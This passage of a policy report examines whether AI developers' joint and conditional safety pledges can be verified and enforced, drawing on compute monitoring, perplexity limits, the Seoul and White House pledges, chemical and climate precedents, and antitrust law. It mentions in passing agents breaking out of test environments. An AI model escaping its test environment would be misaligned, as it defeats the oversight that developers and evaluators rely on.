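Evaluators can inspect only what they know about, and a developer could train a model in an undeclared data centre. Researchers who study international AI agreements have therefore looked for ways to monitor computing itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals that include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices that monitor chips, and audits of declared training runs. The control regime it adopts requires the chips to be moved into monitored facilities first.

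*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a data centre. The verifier would keep only a time-stamped hash, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The operator could later show that its declared work matched the hashes, and therefore that it had run nothing else there. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI system could read all of a developer's code and tell human inspectors only about possible breaches. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the review happened every time and that nobody had tricked the AI.

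These methods would suit a treaty between governments that distrust each other. Companies could adopt some of them by contract, but none yet lets Anthropic check how much computing power OpenAI or Google uses for training.

### One number for progress

Even with full access, evaluators need to know what to measure. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who proposed the industry-wide limits described earlier, wants developers to use perplexity as a common measure of how advanced their models are. In the textbook form of perplexity, lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one half scores 2, and a model that gives it one quarter scores 4.

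Stanciuc reports that OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores for the first time, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest. Perplexity as normally defined is never below 1, so these figures must use a different scale, and developers would have to agree on a scale and a set of texts before comparing scores. As the scores fell, the models became able to converse fluently, then to do expert-level cybersecurity work, and recently to produce results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki wants developers to promise not to pass common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until they understand their models' behaviour and can monitor it better.

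A numerical limit on a model's score has advantages for a reciprocal commitment. An evaluator could measure an unreleased model and report its score without revealing how the developer trained it. The limit would also apply before a model had shown any dangerous ability, so developers would not have to wait for ambiguous test results.

But a limit on perplexity alone would miss much of what makes models capable, and it could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, usually after it has learned to predict text. This can make the model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a developer at the perplexity limit could keep making its models more dangerous.

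A developer could also easily manipulate the score to make its model look worse than it is. If it halved the probability its model gave to every correct word and spread the other half thinly over nonsense words, the textbook perplexity would double. The model would still usually rank the same words first, so it could be almost as useful. A rival that saw only the published score would not notice this, but an evaluator should if they could inspect the model and its training records.

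These objections are weaker against Pachocki's full proposal, which includes other measurements, but he has not yet specified them. Published scores are still a useful early sign that a rival's text training has advanced. A limit would also need tests of what models can do after reinforcement learning, and those tests are prone to the ambiguous results that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy.

### Which promises outsiders can check

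The table judges eight promises by what outsiders and evaluators can do in December 2026.

| Promise | Who can check it | When a breach would probably come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and explain changes | Anyone | Within weeks |
| Give outside testers thirty days before release | The testers | By the day of release |
| Keep filters on a public model | Anyone who tests it | Within days or weeks |
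| Monitor AI agents inside the company | Embedded evaluators | Within months |
| Wait fourteen days before using a new model for research | Evaluators with the usage records | Within months, if they look |
| Delay a training run by six weeks | Employees, and evaluators with the training records | Perhaps only through a leak |
| Protect model weights from state attackers | Specialists who can attack the live systems | Perhaps only after a theft |
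| Stay below a limit on computing or capability | Nobody reliably | Unknown |

Developers can therefore already make reciprocal promises about publication, outside testing and protections on public models, and rivals would soon notice a breach. A promise to slow down is much harder to check, and it is the promise a developer in a close race has most reason to break. Until evaluators check such promises and report breaches quickly, the threat of retaliation will do little to enforce them.

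Outside testers can tell whether a company gave them the promised thirty days with a model before its release, but they may not know that the company is already using a stronger one internally. The promise would also cover models used for the company's own research if the thirty days had to pass before that use began, but the testers would need an evaluator inside the company to tell them when a new model was ready.

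## Have joint and conditional pledges changed behaviour?

A joint pledge could lead more AI companies to make safety promises, lead more of them to keep those promises, or make them less likely to retreat from them later. The evidence so far is strongest for the first effect and weakest for the third.

The effect of a pledge is hard to measure because companies choose whether to sign. Suppose ten careful companies follow 80% of a list of safety practices, ten careless ones follow 40%, and a pledge changes nobody's conduct. If only the careful companies sign, signers will follow twice as many of the practices as non-signers, and the pledge will look effective. It will look harmful if only the careless ones sign, perhaps to improve their image. A fair test has to compare signers with similar companies that did not sign, or compare how signers and non-signers changed after the pledge.

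AI companies have signed three large joint pledges since 2023. All three are voluntary and carry no penalties.

| Pledge | Signers | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, later 16 | Eight commitments, including security tests before release, protection of unreleased model weights, and public reports on what models can do |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | A published safety framework, and no development or deployment of a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's own limits |
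| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen companies had done what it promised. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

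The scores cover only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. But rivals that see no evidence cannot tell a secretive company from a negligent one, so they have nothing to respond to.

The study gives some idea of how far companies kept their promises, but it cannot show that the pledge made them do so, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. It also scored each company only once, so it does not show whether any company backed away from its promises over time.

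Four major developers made a more concrete promise at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when they agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI institute the agreed access. This failure came to light within six months because a tester knows whether it has received a model. Companies still made another voluntary pledge at the next summit, a month after the report.

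### What the Seoul signers published

In Seoul, companies agreed to publish frameworks setting out when they would consider a risk intolerable and how they would keep risks below that threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They were to publish the details by the Paris summit of February 2025.

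By March 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve as following the Seoul summit. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when they signed the Seoul pledge (METR, 2024 edition), so the pledge can explain at most nine of the twelve.

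The pledge probably does explain several of those nine. Meta and Microsoft, for example, published their safety policies in the month of the deadline. This is the best evidence in AI that a joint pledge can lead more companies to make promises. But a simple comparison would mislead, because the three companies with the longest record of safety policies had already done what they promised before they signed.

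The other eight signers did less. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices but did not address severe risks in a framework, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded soon after the deadline that companies had fallen short of their Seoul promises. It warned that they could gain the "reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through.

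Most of these eight companies do not train models close to the frontier, so their missing frameworks may matter little. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, is an exception. A developer that wanted to justify weaker protection against misuse by citing a careless rival could point to Zhipu, which signed the same pledge.

Moonshot did not sign the pledge in Seoul, yet it removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two companies are too few to prove anything about pledges in general, but in this case signing was a poor predictor of what the company did.

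### Signers that loosened their own rules

According to Freshfields' summary, the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for what rivals do. Three leading signers have since published policies with such exceptions or conditions: Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025, and Anthropic in its February 2026 revision.

Anthropic's revision is especially hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, because the company said openly that it could not commit to following its strictest recommendations alone. But none of the three has clearly broken the pledge. Each company decides which risks are intolerable, so it can change its threshold and still say it stays below it. This gives the other signers little to hold it to.

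The other signers seem to have done little about these changes. The closest they came to enforcement was when researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for not publishing a safety report on Grok 4. xAI later published one. But the critics were individual employees, and xAI could satisfy them without slowing down or giving up revenue.

Zhu found that companies weakened many commitments in successive frameworks, which suggests that the Seoul pledge did not prevent retreat, though it might have limited it. Zhu's data could help to settle whether it did, because only some of the commitments repeat promises the company made in Seoul. If signing together makes a promise harder to abandon, companies should have weakened those commitments less often than the others. The test would be imperfect because companies may have agreed in Seoul only to what they already found easy.

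### The White House accord of 2026

President Trump posted the text of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September. The accord came seventeen days after several chief executives had endorsed a slower pace of development, but it contains nothing about pace. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists the signers as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

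The accord has four parts:

- Developers should have internal controls that track what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether the models meet safety requirements, and block them from launching cyberattacks.
- A dedicated team should manage these controls.
- An external auditor should verify that the controls work as expected.
- An independent committee of the board should oversee the team, review the auditor's reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

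The signers state that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to the opposite of a reciprocal commitment, because no company's duties depend on what another does. But the companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could lead to more demanding commitments.

Deutscher notes that the signers had already introduced several of these practices, so finding them at a company next year will not show that the accord worked. The clearest action since then is OpenAI's programme of embedded assessments, but Altman had promised evaluators access more than two weeks before the accord existed.

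Google, Meta and Musk's company would provide better evidence. They do not appear to have hosted embedded evaluators yet, so if they appoint independent auditors with real access in the coming months, the accord will be a plausible cause. Illinois's audit law will make the accord's effect harder to judge, because it requires large developers to hire an auditor anyway. Two months is also too short to learn whether signers will weaken the controls once they delay a valuable product.

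### What Responsible Care did for the chemical industry

The American chemical industry has a much longer record, and researchers can compare companies that signed its pledge with those that did not. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of people who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even careful ones suffered.

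In 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results required. One code, for example, required companies to keep reducing their waste without setting an amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone.

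King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions of 246 chemicals that plants had to report to the government, and gave more weight to the more toxic ones. Because emissions normally depend on a plant's size and what it makes, they estimated what a plant of each size and type would usually emit in a given year, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

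The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their industry. Dirty companies had the most to gain from the technical advice and some protection from critics that membership offered. In Seoul, the most prepared AI companies were among the first to sign, so pledges can attract stronger performers as well as weaker ones.

Members improved no faster after the programme began than before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. In one set of tests, members improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They are therefore more confident that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. Members may also have looked dirtier at the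 start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The industry's total toxic emissions fell by almost half over these years, so without the non-members for comparison, Responsible Care could easily have looked like a success. Any claim that a joint AI pledge worked has the same problem if the evidence is that its signers now do more testing than they did in 2023.

King and Lenox suggest that membership created a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. Activists and regulators may then have turned their attention to non-members, which would explain why those companies improved faster. AI pledges could have a similar effect. A careless developer that signs the White House accord can cite it just as a careful one can, and outsiders know too little about either to tell them apart.

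Later comparisons, which corrected for the kinds of company that joined, found more mixed results. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme, but had fewer accidents. One estimate is about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% drop, while a different method gives a reduction of only 0.7.

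The two findings may be compatible. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas other people bear most of the harm from pollution. A voluntary programme can help companies do what is already in their interest, because they learn from one another how to do it. If that explains the difference, AI pledges should work best against failures that embarrass or damage the developer itself, such as agents that break out of a test environment. They should do less about risks that fall mainly on the public, where companies most need a reason to hold back.

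### Certification without penalties

In 2005, Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory. This was the obvious remedy for a programme in which companies had assessed themselves, but the effects of the requirement are hard to find.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared how accidents changed at members' and non-members' plants once certification became mandatory for members. Across 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) looked at emissions from 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible average effect either.

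One possible reason is that a certifier can only check a company against the programme's rules. If the rules require a plan to reduce waste but no particular reduction, a company can pass with a good plan and high emissions. The White House accord is a little better because it calls for auditors to verify that the controls work. But it sets no standard for how well they must work and no penalty for failing an audit.

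King argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from activists or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The certification studies suggest that these checks may achieve little without that pressure.

King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of nuclear accidents. The institute inspected its members and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered one plant to shut down. The industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them.

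Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete much harder than nuclear plants did. An industry body that found a developer neglecting its safeguards would need a regulator willing to act on the finding. Other treaties have used trade benefits or penalties to keep members from leaving, and none of the AI pledges includes anything comparable.

### The European Union's conditional offer

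Each signer of Responsible Care and the AI pledges committed to act regardless of what the others did. The European Union's climate offer of March 2007 was partly conditional. The EU would cut emissions 20% from the 1990 level by 2020 in any case, and 30% if other countries made similar efforts. In the terms used for AI developers, the 20% cut was an unconditional floor and the 30% offer was a matching clause above it.

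The condition was vague. The EU's formal offer required "comparable emission reductions" from other developed countries and asked the more advanced developing countries to "contribute adequately". The EU would decide for itself whether they had met these terms.

The main test came at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. Groen, Niemann and Oberthür (2012) conclude in *The EU as a Global Leader?* that the EU achieved hardly any of its goals there. The United States, Brazil, South Africa, India and China largely determined the final text, which let countries submit non-binding pledges.

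In May 2010, the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* stated that the conditions for the higher target were "clearly not met", although countries responsible for about 80% of the world's emissions had made some kind of pledge. Shortly before the 2011 Durban summit, the EU's lead negotiator said the EU would neither withdraw the offer nor ease its conditions, according to Eco-Business' *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer for climate talks*. The EU never raised its 2020 target.

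By then, the condition was holding back a cut that had become much cheaper. A recession had reduced emissions, and the Commission had lowered its estimate of what the 20% target would cost in 2020 from €70 billion to €48 billion. It now expected a 30% cut to cost €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the EU had once been prepared to pay for 20%. But businesses had less money to invest, and while Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted deeper cuts, Italy and Poland led the opposition. Opponents could conveniently cite the unmet condition as a reason to stay at 20%.

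A developer could get stuck in the same way. Suppose it promises ten days of outside testing in any case, and thirty if its rivals do the same. If better tools later make thirty days cost no more than ten used to, it could offer thirty on its own. But its managers may prefer to keep waiting for the rivals, because the policy allows it.

The EU, however, kept to its floor, the unconditional 20% cut, after the failure in Copenhagen. The European Environment Agency reports that emissions were 26% below the 1990 level by 2019. In 2020, during the pandemic, they were 34% below it. Renewable energy, greater efficiency, changes in industry and warmer winters all contributed, so little of the fall can be credited to the conditional offer. The EU had also put the 20% target into binding law in 2009, so this is encouraging evidence for unconditional floors, but mostly for those that a court can enforce.

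### Why the offer moved so few others

The EU's extra cut of ten percentage points offered other countries only a small reward. According to Groen and colleagues, the EU produced about 13% of the world's emissions in 2005, so the extra cut amounted to only a little over 1% of the global total. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012) calculates that a cut by any major emitter makes it cheaper for the others to reduce their own emissions, which widens the range of possible deals. But the savings alone seemed too small to change a country's policy, and domestic politics gave extra weight to powerful groups that would lose from stricter rules.

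Other governments also had reason to doubt Europe's offers. Before the 1997 Kyoto summit, the EU proposed a 15% cut in emissions, but its members had worked out national contributions that added up to only 9.2%, according to the Climate Policy Info Hub. They planned to find the rest after an international agreement. In Copenhagen, the open disagreement over the 30% target may have raised similar doubts.

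A condition can also make a promise less inspiring. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments across ten high-emitting countries and found that only unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy among people abroad. If researchers and customers react to AI companies' pledges the same way, a pledge with a matching clause will do less than an unconditional one to start the race to the top that Amodei describes.

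Conditional promises can increase cooperation in some circumstances. *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which one leader and three followers contributed to a shared good. The leader's conditional promise could increase contributions if it was credible, or if keeping it made a large difference to the followers. But both effects were significant only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from what the group achieved.

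A leading AI developer could meet some of these conditions more easily than the EU did. It is one of only a few companies at the frontier, so its safeguards affect a much larger share of the total danger than the share of global emissions covered by the EU's extra cut. Embedded evaluators could make its promise more credible. The harder problem is that if every developer slows down equally, the leader stays in front, and its rivals may suspect that this was the purpose of the offer.

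## May competitors lawfully agree to hold back?

Rivals and others may suspect that a leading developer proposes an equal slowdown to keep its lead. Competition law treats agreements between competitors to limit or delay production as among the most harmful they can make. On 18 September 2026, six days after leaders of four AI companies publicly agreed that development should slow, four customers sued the companies. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable.

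### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. A company can break it only by agreeing with others, and the agreement need not be written down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a Justice Department manual under which an "understanding or meeting of the minds" is enough for a criminal case, even if nobody has acted on it yet. But companies that watch each other and independently decide to do the same thing have not made an agreement.

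Once there is an agreement, a court uses one of two main tests. It condemns some kinds of agreement *per se*, without asking whether they did any harm. These include fixing prices, dividing up customers and restricting output. It judges most others under the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits for competition with the harm. Two petrol stations that agree on a price would lose even if the price was fair, but if they developed a safer pump together, the court would compare the project's benefits and harms to competition.

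Even under the rule of reason, developers may not be able to defend a slowdown by arguing that it might prevent a catastrophe. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it thought cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. One of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reads this case as arguably preventing courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another thinks the rule of reason can handle legitimate cooperation. No court appears to have decided the question for a risk as large as the one AI developers describe.

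The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases. Private plaintiffs can normally claim three times their loss. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal six-month pause made their subscriptions 10% less valuable. Their loss would be $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million.

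Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets a similar rule, but it also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination than an agreement, and specifically mentions limits on technical development. It allows agreements that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. The last condition would be hard to meet if every leading developer paused. The EU's top competition official seems unlikely to be sympathetic, judging by the Law360 article *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

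### Which designs are risky

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has written most directly about these questions. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, he warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one. His 2025 paper compares the four versions of coordinated pausing described earlier. The table extends that comparison to the other designs, and its risk ratings are judgements.

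| Design | Is there an agreement? | Likely treatment in a US court | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own release or matching clause | No, unless it arranged the clause with rivals | No case under section 1 | Low |
| A public invitation to rivals to match | Only if they accept | Depends on proof of an agreement | Low to moderate |
| Shared safety tests or standards | Usually | Rule of reason | Low to moderate |
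| A common auditor whose findings make everyone pause | Probably | Unsettled | High |
| An agreed limit on training or release | Yes | Possibly condemned outright | High |
| A contract that also pays developers to hold back | Yes | Possibly condemned outright | Highest |
| A pause required by law | No | Lawful | Very low |

OpenAI's charter shows how a company's own conditional promise can become an agreement. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone else's agreement. But *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and that the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

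Public invitations are harder to classify. Because the endorsements of Amodei's September essay named no rate, date or condition, the subscribers may struggle to prove that the companies agreed on anything. But the FTC can act against an invitation even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told investors that the company would stop competing for its only rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone. An AI company that says it will hold back if its rivals do is making the same kind of offer. Its reason is better and the offer doesn't concern prices, but a cautious lawyer would still want to review the wording before the company made it public.

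Felstead thinks an agreement to pause carries considerable antitrust risk because it looks like an ordinary restriction of output. If developers use a common auditor instead, each signs a separate contract, but one developer's failed test still stops the others' work. He sees a possible argument for the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective. Courts have applied that rule to sports leagues because teams must agree on rules to have a game to sell. The comparison is not very close, since AI companies can sell models without agreeing to pause.

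An assurance contract could break competition law even if it never takes effect. If four developers must sign and only three do, nobody has to hold back, but the three have still agreed on what they would do, and that agreement can itself be an offence. A refund bonus would make matters worse, because someone would be paying competitors to sign a promise to restrict output. An organiser would need legal advice before collecting the first signature.

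### Guidance and advance review

The Justice Department and the FTC could say in advance which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept. In December 2024 they withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, voted against the withdrawal. As of July, the agencies were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

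The old guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to harm competition. One covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts remained outside it. Felstead doubts that these zones would help frontier developers. If there are six of them, three can join a research project, but adding a fourth would leave only two outside. This limit is a problem for safety pledges, which usually work better the more developers join.

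Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, and several preferred guidance or this kind of review. But Just Security notes that these procedures often take months, which is too slow when cooperation is urgent. The delay matters less for a standing agreement on thirty days of testing than for a pause after a dangerous discovery. Neither guidance nor a favourable reply would stop subscribers from suing, and a later administration could change its mind.

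A top American official said in September that enforcers needed more details about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360. The companies could supply those details by submitting a draft.

### An exemption from Congress

Only a new law could give much protection against private lawsuits. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, the companies would then owe $120 million instead of $360 million. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so he would add an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers and are transparent, temporary and open to review.

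Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed going further in July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI if their only purpose is to reduce certain security risks, including weapons, loss of control, and AI that improves itself dangerously. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before starting, but would not need its approval.

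If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. A company that also wanted to protect its lead could find this difficult to prove. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the overall risk. That provision would matter for joint release clauses, which let competitors lower their safeguards together whenever an outsider does. The bill would offer little help to companies that agreed to such clauses, although it protects agreements to hold back.

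In the House, Bob Latta had proposed a similar exemption in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require notice to the FTC as well. It would also let either agency remove the protection if it determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. Developers could rely less on this exemption because an agency could withdraw it on its own.

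Neither proposal appears to have become law. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the Senate's work on the defence bill. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the separate bill after its introduction on 23 July. Google supports that bill, but the statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) praises it for helping companies share threat intelligence and develop standards, and doesn't mention pauses.

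### A scheme run by the government

Developers that pause because a law requires it do not break the Sherman Act, and they may jointly ask for such a law. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the subscribers suing them do not object to that. A legal requirement would also bind careless developers. One of the Chamber's experts prefers regulation partly because the major developers have shown that their incentives do not lead them to keep AI safe.

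In September, Amodei made a smaller request, asking the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let developers compare dangers and draft common standards, but it would not necessarily cover an agreement to train more slowly.

### Would joint limits protect the leading companies?

Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes his worry that they are asking for barriers to new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar reaction from the administration, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request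 "a ruse". One of the Chamber's experts says that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

The usual reply is that a slowdown helps outsiders. If three leaders stop for six months, a fourth company that was three months behind ends up three months ahead. This is a good answer to the fear that a voluntary pause would shut out newcomers, but it doesn't work if a law binds the newcomers too, and Ferguson was objecting to a pause combined with such a law.

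Subscribers could still object to an agreement to delay new models. Suppose three developers each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, and all three agree to wait. They put off $30 billion of spending while their customers keep paying for the old models. If no developer outside the agreement is close enough to take those customers, the companies can profit from the delay whether or not it makes anyone safer.

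An honest safety agreement and a self-serving one can therefore look much the same from outside. Felstead's conditions help distinguish them, because a company seeking protection from competition would gain little from a pause that ends as soon as a specific danger has passed. The agreement should also leave prices alone and apply only to models with the dangerous capability, so that smaller companies can keep competing. One weakness of the Schiff–Banks bill is that it would keep the companies' notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals could not check what the signers had told the government. The scope and length of a pause could be made public even if sensitive details need protection.

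### Obstacle or excuse?

Without a new law, a private contract among most frontier developers to cap training or delay releases would carry so much legal risk that few company lawyers would approve it. No court has ruled on such a contract, but existing law comes close to preventing one in practice.

For most other designs, antitrust law mainly discourages companies from trying. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaborations, and Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but they tested only publicly available models, possibly because they feared regulators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for its members to share safety information. But Just Security blames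 antitrust fears for the lack of a coordinated response to foreign companies that copy capabilities from American models, even though the copying hurts all the American companies.

Altman is right that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to test its models, work with evaluators or make promises of its own, so developers cannot blame antitrust law if they fail to do so. The law does influence which reciprocal commitments they choose. A release clause needs no agreement and carries little legal risk, while a contract that held several developers to the same limit could bring a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But unconditional floors and matching clauses carry as little legal risk as release clauses, and a developer can adopt either without asking a rival or a regulator.
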